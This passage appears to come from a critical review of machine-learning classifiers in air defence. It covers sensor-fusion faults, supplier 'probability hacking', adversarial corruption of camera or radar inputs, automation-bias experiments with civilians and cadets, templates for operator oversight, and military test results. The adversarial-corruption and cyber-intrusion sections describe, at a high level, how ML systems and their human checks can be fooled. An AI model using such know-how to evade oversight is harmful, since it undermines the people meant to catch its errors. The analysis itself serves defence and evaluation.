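The fault appeared only when Bayizere ran the three trained detectors together with nothing to detect. Testing each detector separately could not have revealed it, since all three were right. A test with a drone present would also have missed it, because high confidence in the answer "drone" is evidence of a drone. Any fused system should be tested with nothing to detect before it is connected to an alarm.

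The work is a preprint by a single researcher, Bayizere, and its data need careful interpretation. The abstract still gives an accuracy of 96.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.2% for the fused system. But Bayizere explains in notes added to the second version that no accuracy can be reported for that system, because its three detectors were trained on unrelated datasets.

Each detector's results are also weaker than they appear. The radio detector missed only 13 of 1,776 recordings with a drone, but raised false alarms on 14 of 384 without one, or 3.6%. The sound detector was 98.1% accurate, but a simple program using four statistics reached 93.3% on the same recordings. Bayizere explains that the drone sounds and the other sounds came from different collections, so a program could score well by recognising which collection a recording came from. All 2,200 images in the camera test contained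 a drone, so the test could not measure false alarms.

To his credit, Bayizere published these problems, including results that contradict the original claims. He also simulated how the fusion formula performs when the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. The formula had small effects on the F1 score, raising it by 0.005 when the detectors' errors were independent and lowering it by 0.015 when they were strongly correlated.

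### Probability hacking

Janssens and Middeldorp use the term "probability hacking" for adjusting data or performance measures until a system appears more accurate than it is. They include cases where nobody intends to deceive, such as their earlier example of a supplier that trained a radar network only on fixed-wing drones.

In one example of deliberate manipulation, an armed force urgently needs a radar that detects small drones with at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer delivers a network whose reported accuracy meets this requirement, but cites trade secrets and refuses to disclose how it was developed. The network had been trained only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee had manipulated the accuracy figure. In a hailstorm, the system reacts too early. The commander trusts it and fires, then has no time to reload and loses the base.

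A supplier can also reach a target score without falsifying anything. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% and each test uses 100 objects. By chance, it will score 85% or more in about 13% of tests. If the supplier runs ten tests with different objects and reports only the best, the chance of reaching 85% rises to about 75%. With 1,000 objects per test, a score that high would almost never occur by chance, so the buyer needs to know how many objects each test used and how many tests the supplier ran.

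To prevent such problems, Janssens and Middeldorp propose a scenario-based design method. Its users begin with a capability gap, meaning something existing equipment can't do, such as detecting a small drone against a cluttered background. They then describe a situation in which the new system would have to close the gap, including the weather, the landscape, the opponents and the legal basis for using force. Lawyers, engineers and military users work through this scenario together to identify the system's requirements. They then write these requirements into procurement rules, standards or policy.

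Janssens and Middeldorp's main requirement is pre-registration. Before testing, the developer would record the research design, the choice of data and the errors the data may contain, and later add every update. They argue that a commander cannot check a network's outputs in real time, so this scrutiny has to happen before deployment.

Pre-registration would expose the ten attempts in the example above, and a buyer who read that all the training drones had fixed wings could ask for other types. Pre-registration would not stop an employee from entering false figures. Janssens and Middeldorp consider probability hacking very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards. That seems too pessimistic, because a buyer who tested the network on fresh recordings made in bad weather could find that its accuracy was below 85%, though the buyer might not learn who had changed the number.

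Both of their cases are hypothetical, so they do not show how often this happens in defence procurement.

### When one sensor is wrong

The most detailed recent test of fusion with a corrupted sensor comes from research on autonomous driving. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered either the camera images or the radar data in recorded road scenes, but never both. They then ran five existing fusion models on the altered data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances.

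The table shows one model of each kind. The detection score, mean average precision, is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false detections. The changes are relative to the same model's result on unaltered data.

| Change to one sensor | Detection score (CRN) | Distance error (Cam&mmWave) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: mild vertical blur | −14% | +251% |
| Camera: strong vertical blur | −25% | +412% |
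| Radar: 70% of points removed | −3% | +3% |
| Radar: false points added, half as many as the real ones | −7% | +2% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | −8% | +13% |

According to Zhou and colleagues, corrupting the radar data does little harm because the models rely mostly on the camera. The models find objects in the image, then discard or give little weight to radar points that do not fit. Radar therefore cannot make up for a camera failure, and the small effect of corrupting its data does not show that it is the more robust sensor.

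In air defence, radar normally finds an object long before a camera can, so a fused system may well depend mainly on its radar instead. The percentages do not apply to air defence, but a system with two sensors can still behave almost as if it had one, and corrupting each sensor in turn is a way to find out which one it depends on. Buyers could require this test for every fused system.

The driving test is also easier to withstand than deliberate deception. Zhou and colleagues degraded the whole scene and measured average performance. An attacker who wanted to hide one missile would need to affect only that track, which would barely change an average over hundreds of objects. They also did not test simultaneous attacks on both sensors or attacks on the communication links, and an air defence has to expect both kinds.

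### How well the remedies work

Calibration changes a classifier's confidence but not its labels, so Luo and colleagues' first network would still have labelled the Ehang a bird in most cases. Bayizere could not calibrate his alert levels because he had no suitable field recordings.

A system could instead reject inputs unlike its training data and send them to a person. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan tested this with simulated echoes from five drone types and birds. They held back one, two or three types, trained a network on the rest, and drew a boundary around the known types in the network's internal measurements, outside which anything would count as unknown. They also added artificial spectrograms consistent with the physics of rotors to enlarge the training data.

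The network classified the known types with 93% to 97% accuracy. Its ability to detect unknown drones was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system rates a random unknown drone as less familiar than a random known object. This should be close to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.245 with one type held back from training, 0.489 with two and 0.564 with three. When only the racing drone was held back, the system usually rated it as more familiar than the known objects.

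Kulhandjian and Aslanyan instead emphasise that their method can sort unknown drones by type once these have been separated from the rest, with a score of 0.92 out of 1 for two unknown types. But sorting is useful only if the system first recognises that a drone is unknown, and on these figures it usually would not. In their comparison of training methods, a network trained without artificial data sorted the unknown types just as well.

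Cross-checks between sensors are more promising, though Zhou and colleagues have only proposed them, not tested them. One of their measures divides the difference between two distance estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If a radar places a drone at 3,000 metres with an uncertainty of 20 metres, and a camera system places it at 3,600 metres with an uncertainty of 400, the result is 600/420, or about 1.4, which is no cause for alarm. With an alarm threshold of 3, the estimates could differ by up to 1,260 metres without triggering it. The less precise sensor limits what the check can find. A second radar would therefore be a better check on distance, while a camera would be better for checking whether the object has wings or rotors.

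Disagreement between two sensors also does not show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both sensors' readings with a prediction from earlier data, which an air defence tracker already calculates. This should work against a sudden jump, but it would work less well if the false data drifted slowly from the truth, because the track and the prediction would drift too.

To prepare a network for the complete failure of a sensor, engineers can randomly blank out one input during training, so that the network learns to work with the others. Zhou and colleagues also propose this, again without results, and note that it may reduce accuracy somewhat in normal conditions. A deceived sensor is also harder to detect than a blank input, because it continues to deliver plausible data.

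The nearest measured result comes from Karahan and Şanlıöz, who trained a network on spectrograms in several colour schemes. In ten paired training runs, this raised accuracy under the worst of those schemes by 1.7 percentage points compared with a standard method. It did not improve accuracy on another kind of image processing left out of training. Training a network on one kind of disturbance may similarly do little to prepare it for another.

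### Open data and secret signatures

Researchers outside the armed forces mostly work with commercial drones, and even for these, data are scarce. The archive that Karahan and Şanlıöz examined contains images but not the radar recordings used to make them, so nobody can use it to check a rotor's speed or test a different way of processing the signal. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods, describes inconsistent test procedures that make comparison difficult. It also mentions a fusion system that includes radar, but the system's dataset was never released.

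A recording of how a cruise missile or combat aircraft appears on a particular radar could help an opponent disguise the aircraft or avoid the radar, so armed forces have good reason to keep it secret. A defence ministry may therefore have much better classifiers than the published ones, or its classifiers may have the same faults and outsiders have been unable to find them.

Part of the gap could be closed without revealing any hostile signature. Bayizere asks for synchronised recordings of the same space from a radio receiver, microphones and a camera, with and without drones. The recordings without drones, of birds, wind, airliners and radio interference, would be enough to measure how often the sensors raise false alarms at the same time. A civilian or commercial radar could be added, since recordings from a military one might reveal how well it performs. Detection rates for military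 targets would still have to come from non-public tests.

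## Experiments with human operators

If a machine-learning classifier labels an airliner hostile, the last safeguard is usually an operator who is supposed to notice the mistake. In experiments, people reject much of the wrong advice a machine gives them, but they also abandon some correct answers when it disagrees with them. The largest experiments used civilians and cadets, so they are weaker evidence about trained crews.

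Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. Operators make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, such as a false hostile label. They make an error of omission when they fail to respond to a threat, such as a missile, because the machine did not flag it.

### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

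Participants had to decide whether a pictured aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

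Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right half the time, so it differed from their own answer in half of those rounds. Since people have little reason to change an answer that the adviser confirms, participants probably changed theirs in nearly half of the rounds where the advice differed.

| Participants | Changed their answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
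| Least background in AI | 20% |
| Moderate background, at the peak | 25% |
| Most background in AI | 16% |
| No practice round correct | Over 25% |
| All five practice rounds correct | 18% |

The first three figures are predictions from a statistical model, and the last two are plain averages. "Background" combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise and fall to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, people with no background distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with the most background know when to check it.

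The pattern is modest, and changing an answer is sometimes right. Among participants with low practice scores, those with more AI background made better use of the advice. The share of changes that corrected an error rather than creating one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points. Harder rounds, with less time and more of the aircraft hidden, raised it by 3.5 points. The harder rounds always came last, so tiredness may explain part of that increase.

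Horowitz and Kahn argue that civilians are suitable participants because fairly junior personnel do this kind of task and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. The practice scores make this doubtful. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who cannot identify an aircraft unaided has little chance of noticing that a label is wrong.

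The advice was also wrong far more often than a usable military system would be. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an adviser they know little about, but it cannot show whether they would notice a rare mistake after months of correct outputs.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy took part in a repeat of the experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 of the earlier civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds correct, compared with 52% for these civilians.

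Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong but the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

These percentages overstate how well people resisted wrong advice. With only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only participants whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up about one in nine correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about one in three. When the participant and the AI both chose the wrong answer, the experiment did not count the uncorrected error as automation bias.

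Kahn and colleagues also report that participants failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high, because the 516 rounds used in the calculation seem to include those in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, which is close to 516. If matching rounds were included, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice.

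The cadets' lower rate of automation bias may come from their military training or their education about AI, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of either. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited. More of them than of the civilians studied science or engineering, and they took part three years later, when AI tools were much more common. AI background had no significant effect in the regression, which does not fit the Dunning–Kruger explanation well. However, the regression tested for a linear effect and could have missed one in which bias rises and then falls as AI background increases.

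Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible if the descriptions were accurate, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. A supplier could exploit the same habit with misleading test results.

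### From operator to supervisor

Much of the published evidence about Patriot missile crews comes from long experience with the system rather than controlled experiments. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). The system can work under an approval rule (semi-automatic mode) or a veto rule (automatic mode). Hawley found that operators in automatic mode had few opportunities to influence the steps before firing.

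Studies Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode after using it against them in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley urged caution in 1992, without success.

After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. His account is valuable because he knew the crews and the system, but it is a personal one by someone whose warnings the Army had ignored, and it gives no rates of missed errors.

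Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain the underlying problem in *The Human Side of Automation*, a guide based on earlier research. When software takes over the moment-to-moment work, operators become supervisors. They may then lose situational awareness (perceiving what is in the sky, understanding it and predicting what will happen next). Their skills also decay. An operator who hasn't classified tracks by hand for months may have to do so when the software fails, probably in the most difficult conditions.

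Because automated aids can improve performance and reduce workload while they work properly, it is easy to overlook the problems that arise when people have to take over again, especially from a highly automated aid.

Operators also become less vigilant when errors are rare. If a classifier mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator handles 200 tracks a shift, the operator will see an error about once every five shifts, and every other check will confirm that the classifier was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

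A more accurate machine may still be the better choice, even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 1% of tracks to 0.1%, and operators become less alert and catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors would then fall from 0.2% of tracks to 0.06%.

Another mechanism is anchoring, in which a first impression influences how people judge later evidence. An operator who sees the label "hostile" may interpret a turn towards the defended site as an attack and overlook a matching flight plan. In both aircraft experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice, so their own answer was the first impression. An air defence screen may display the label from the start, in which case the label could have a stronger influence than the advice did in the experiments.

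Experts can also lose track of events when they have too much to do. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues developed a decision aid for US Navy tactical officers, who direct a ship's defence from its combat information centre. Tests of the existing equipment in busy coastal scenarios had shown that even experienced officers periodically lost situational awareness. An aid that reduced the workload at such moments could improve human control, even if it made a quiet watch more monotonous.

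### Rejecting correct advice

Operators can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. In air defence, repeated false alarms could lead a crew to dismiss a real one. Some of this distrust is reasonable if, as in the earlier intrusion example, only one alarm in a hundred is correct.

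A human check can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 tracks. Operators correct 80 of these errors but also wrongly override 2% of the 9,900 correct labels, which adds 198 errors. The total is then 218, more than twice as many as without the operators. If they still corrected 80 errors, they would have to override fewer than 0.8% of the correct labels to reduce the total.

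The result is very different if operators check only tracks labelled hostile. In the earlier example of two sensors that always made the same mistakes, only 17 of every 100 such labels were true. Operators with the same abilities would correct about 66 of the 83 false labels and, on average, wrongly override fewer than one of the 17 true ones. That could prevent many mistaken engagements, although a single wrong override might let a missile through. A test of operators therefore has to count both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject.

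### Remedies for automation bias

Displaying the machine's uncertainty is promising because people respond to information about reliability. Among civilians with perfect practice scores, about 20% changed their answer when advised by a well-tested AI, and 16% when advised by one still in testing. But participants were told only how much testing the AI had undergone. They did not see a separate probability for each aircraft, which an air defence display would need. That probability would also have to be calibrated, or operators will learn to trust a misleading number.

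Having operators judge first gives them an opinion of their own to compare with the machine's. Both aircraft experiments used this procedure in every round, so they cannot show whether it works better than displaying the label immediately. The procedure does not prevent automation bias, since participants still gave up correct answers. The first judgement also takes time. Ten seconds would be acceptable for a slow aircraft, but would use about an eighth of the 81 seconds in the earlier missile example.

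Explanations of a machine's output have had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people check the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For an air defence operator, a display of the transponder reply, flight plan and recent changes in height would probably be more useful than a fluent paragraph justifying the machine's label, because the operator could check the evidence.

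Inserted test cases address the problem of rare faults. If an operator normally encounters one classifier error in five shifts, adding two artificial errors per shift would raise that to 11 in the same period. Supervisors would also learn what share of the artificial errors the operator catches. The software would have to keep artificial tracks away from weapons and other units, and reveal each one quickly so that nobody dismissed a real threat as a test. Neither aircraft experiment tried this method, and its effect on crews would need a separate trial.

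Training on failures gives operators practice at taking over. It may also change how much they trust the machine, because experiencing one failure affects them more than a long series of correct outputs. Exercises therefore also need to include cases where the machine is right and the operator is tempted to overrule it, since training only on failures may teach distrust. General knowledge about AI is probably not enough to prevent overreliance. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training.

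Designers can also decide not to automate a step. Cummings and Guerlain planned an interface for US Navy operators supervising Tomahawk missiles using a decision ladder, a diagram of the information and reasoning needed at each stage of a decision. They considered it as important to find steps that software should not take over as to find steps it could. In air defence, software might gather evidence about an aircraft's identity but leave the final label blank until an operator fills it in.

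### Writing down what the operator has to do

An instruction to "supervise the AI" does not specify what an operator should look for or when to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for specifying both. It describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and applies the template to air traffic control. The last column of the table adapts that example to a classifier that labels tracks as hostile.

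| What to specify | Air traffic control | Possible air defence version |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Controllers for each sector, supervisors for several | Identification operators, a supervisor for the whole air picture |
| Signals | Conflict alerts, unusual predictions, disagreement with flight strips | Hostile label, radar track, IFF reply, flight plan |
| Risk assessment | Severity, recent reliability of the AI, the controller's own workload | The same, plus time to impact and any data source the sensors share |
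| Options | Accept, override, modify, ask others, disable a function, escalate | Accept, relabel as unknown, request another sensor, withhold fire, leave automatic mode |
| Records | Every action and voice exchange | The evidence displayed, the decision and the time of each |

The template also covers work that operators cannot do during a shift. Engineers and experienced controllers review the logs for recurring errors, for example weekly or monthly, and developers retrain the model if necessary. Compliance staff check the system against regulations and can suspend it. An air defence operator might notice that a classifier keeps mistaking one type of airliner for a bomber, but someone else has to fix the classifier.

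Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four kinds of work. In the hiring example, they found that two people were assigned to oversee the same system and that each might leave the job to the other. A missile battery and its headquarters could make the same mistake. The air traffic control example is a worked specification, not an experiment, so it does not show that controllers would catch more errors.

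The options have no time limits, so for air defence the specification also has to set a deadline and state what happens if nobody decides by then. Air traffic controllers can usually ask the pilot what is happening, and they may have a basic back-up system that lets aircraft land if the main one fails. An air defence crew may get no reply, and withholding fire is dangerous if the track is a missile.

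The operator might spend 20 of the 81 seconds left for judgement on the missile comparing the label with the IFF reply and flight plan, and another 20 consulting a second sensor. If the evidence still conflicted, the operator would refer the case to the officer with engagement authority, who would have 41 seconds left. The launcher would not fire without that officer's approval. A crew can rehearse this procedure in a simulator while observers measure whether the information arrives in time, whether the operator notices the conflict and whether the officer has enough time to intervene.

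### From the laboratory to an attack

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) cites research showing that people defer to automated systems more under pressure and stress. She warns that a human in the loop can become "ornamental", giving only the appearance of control. A seven-second limit in a survey creates some time pressure, but no participant fears for their life, has been awake all night or has to contradict a senior officer. The cadets' 8.3% therefore should not be used as the error rate of a missile crew.

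Comparisons between designs probably carry over from experiments to real operations better than the error rates themselves. If trained operators catch more errors with one display than with another in several realistic simulations, that is a good reason to prefer it, although stress could still change the result.

Displays are hard to compare in experiments when machine errors are rare. For example, to test whether a new display helps operators catch 90% of machine errors instead of 80%, researchers need about 200 errors with each display by the usual statistical standards. With one error per session, that means 400 sessions with trained operators. Putting 20 errors in each session reduces this to 20 sessions, but operators would soon expect the machine to fail and would check it more carefully than on a normal watch.

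Inserted test cases could partly solve this problem if many units used them during routine watches. Two artificial errors per shift at each of 20 operator positions would provide 400 test cases in ten shifts. The operators would be doing their normal work with their usual equipment, and most of the machine's outputs would still be correct. Researchers would learn much more about boredom and habit than they can from a survey, but little about how the same operators would behave during a missile attack.

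## Military exercises and official tests

Armed forces can test software, crews and weapons together, with real equipment and skilled opponents, which laboratory researchers can rarely do. However, armed forces often publish only a success rate or a quotation, while laboratory researchers usually publish their methods. Many of the published figures come from the service that ran the test or the company that built the system.

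### Cyber exercises and weapon audits

NATO's cyber-defence centre in Estonia has organised an exercise called Locked Shields almost every year since 2010. National teams defend the computer networks of a fictional country, including its air defence systems, while a team of attackers tries to break in. The attackers react to what the defenders do.

In *Machine Learning-based Detection of C&C Channels with a Focus on the Locked Shields Cyber Defense Exercise* (2019), Känzig, Meier and colleagues trained a random forest on a participating team's recordings from the 2017 and 2018 exercises to recognise the connections intruders use to control machines they have taken over. They reported a precision of 99% and a detection rate above 90%. They estimated that the classifier would have found 10 of the 12 control servers in the first hours of the 2018 exercise.

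The attackers in those recordings were skilled people, which makes this a harder test than most. But the researchers ran the classifier afterwards, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. Precision would also be lower on a working network, where attacks are rarer than in an exercise that fits many into a few days.

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cybersecurity weaknesses in nearly every weapon system under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one test the intrusion detector detected the intruders, but it showed red all the time and the operators had learned to ignore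 it, as the base-rate calculation predicts for a detector with too many false alarms.

GAO did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were part of an air defence. In a 2021 follow-up, it found that the Pentagon was testing more and giving programmes better access to experts. But three of the five contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them.

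In March, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). DOT&E counts cyber attack among the five main challenges for the Missile Defense System, the American network of radars, interceptors and command software against ballistic missiles. The other four are making realistic imitations of enemy missiles, building trustworthy simulations, coordinating engagements between different weapons, and improving test ranges. DOT&E listed the same five a year earlier and noted then that they had not changed from the year before.

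An unchanged list does not prove that nobody made progress, but the lack of adequate simulations is a serious gap. Testers cannot fire a hundred missiles at a real battery, so evidence about large attacks has to come mostly from simulations, which DOT&E does not yet consider adequate. DOT&E also had too little data on the collection of tools that US Cyber Command uses in its own operations to make even a preliminary judgement of their effectiveness, or to judge how well they would withstand a cyber attack.

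### Patriot's new radar and the Army's command system

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links radars and launchers, so that a battery can fire at a track from another unit's radar. It succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests between 2015 and autumn 2025, according to a count by its maker, Northrop Grumman, reported in ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). The equipment changed over those ten years and the Army chose the conditions, so the results can't be treated as independent trials of one unchanged system, which would have put the true success rate above 91% with 95% confidence.

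In an August 2025 test, LTAMDS, the radar due to replace Patriot's current one, detected, tracked and classified a target standing in for an aircraft or cruise missile. IBCS then calculated how to engage it, and a Patriot interceptor hit the target, the Army reported in *Army Successfully Demonstrates LTAMDS 360° Engagement Capability at White Sands Missile Range* (DVIDS).

On 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missile targets in a "contested environment", according to the Army's account in Sherman (2025), *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*. Defense Daily's *Army Uses IBCS To Help Defeat Cruise Missile Threats* adds that the contested conditions were simulated. "Contested" usually refers to jamming or cyber attack, but the Army did not specify which it used or how strong it was. Two hits out of two are weak evidence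 by themselves, since a system with a true success rate of only 22% would hit both targets about one time in twenty.

The test office, DOT&E, was less satisfied with the new LTAMDS radar. It judged the radar "not currently suitable" for use because it was unreliable and took unacceptably long to set up and pack away. A radar that is slow to move is easier for an enemy to find and hit. LTAMDS also failed some requirements for transport and natural conditions. DOT&E put its findings on the radar's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles, and on its resistance to cyber attack, in a classified report in April 2025. It did not have enough data to judge the radar's performance against tactical ballistic missiles.

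The successful intercept in August is consistent with this verdict, because a radar can work throughout a planned afternoon test and still break down too often to guard a city for a month.

### Software against human battle managers

The US Air Force has compared software with its battle managers in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers are the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, companies and a military team wrote software for one part of a battle manager's work, and crews tried it in simulated combat.

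| Trial | Speed | Options | Share that were workable | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid ones | Error rate similar to humans' | Air Force |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | About 8 seconds, humans 16 minutes | 10, humans 3 | "Not necessarily" all | General Claude, to reporters |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Similar to humans'; 70% in one case | Air Force |
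| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute, humans 19 minutes | No number | 97% for the best tool, humans 48% | Air Force |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No number | No figure | One operator |

For DASH-1, developers wrote programs that recommended possible responses to an object on the screen, whether attack, rescue or resupply. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. Because every crew used the software second, practice may explain part of the improvement. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

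DASH-2 tested software for choosing the best weapon for a target, which air defences must also do. Published figures for the software's speed differ widely. It was 120 times faster per batch of plans and 400 times faster per plan, according to Major General Robert Claude's figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, put it at 16 times faster. The two officers may have been timing different things, such as the program alone and the program and its user together.

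Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to check one problem's solutions, so in practice which ones anyone looked at would depend on the program's own ranking.

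Henley says the software was as accurate as humans, and predicts that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Claude was more cautious. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he told The War Zone that a program might, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor would detect little. Such a plan would look reasonable to anyone who did not know the weapon or had forgotten the forecast.

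In DASH-3, American, British and Canadian crews planned complete operations. According to Air Force figures in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, 97% of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the humans' plans. Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems, and they had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the best program had carefully prepared the briefing material so that its software could read it.

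The 97% is also the best score among seven teams' programs, while the 48% describes the human crews in general. If all seven programs were equally good, and each wrote 30 plans with an 85% chance of being valid, the best would score about 93% on average. The Air Force did not publish the other programs' scores or the number of plans, so outsiders cannot correct for the effect of selecting the best score.

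DASH-3 could not fully test whether developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

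The MASH trial joined the programs from earlier trials into a chain. One program recommended actions, the next matched weapons to them, and the last added supporting aircraft and other help. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an officer whose team had taken up to an hour to complete one task and could now complete five or six in that time. Ohlund was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Accuracy matters more in a chain than in a single step. If three programs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

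The Air Force reported another DASH trial in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions crew workload data but gives no figures for speed or correct plans.

These trials are good evidence that software can produce plans far faster than people. They are weaker evidence about air defence, because crews had minutes or an hour and were mostly planning operations, not deciding whether a track was an airliner. With 81 seconds left for judgement, as in the earlier missile example, an operator who took ten seconds to check each of ten proposed engagements would run out of time on the ninth. A program that proposed only two engagements, with the evidence for each, would probably be more useful.

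Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours narrow uses of AI. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can check the answers in such cases because they still have a fairly good idea of what those answers should look like.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned American system to defend the homeland against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. It would combine space and ground sensors, several kinds of interceptor and a common command-and-control system. The Pentagon raised its cost estimate to $185 billion in March 2026, according to *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years, but General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, replied that the estimate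 did not reflect what the Pentagon was building.

In August 2026, Guetlein revealed the first large tests. Later that month, his deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests checked the command software and new links between sensors and weapons, over larger distances than in any earlier test (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). One test took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Companies with and without contracts came to watch.

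Guetlein called the tests very promising, but neither general gave results. Gibson said that the programme's aim is to find out where the system fails. That is the right aim for early tests, and outsiders would learn most from knowing what those failures were. Larger tests are due over the next year if Congress provides the money. Novelly reports in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) that Guetlein has warned that the programme depends on this funding.

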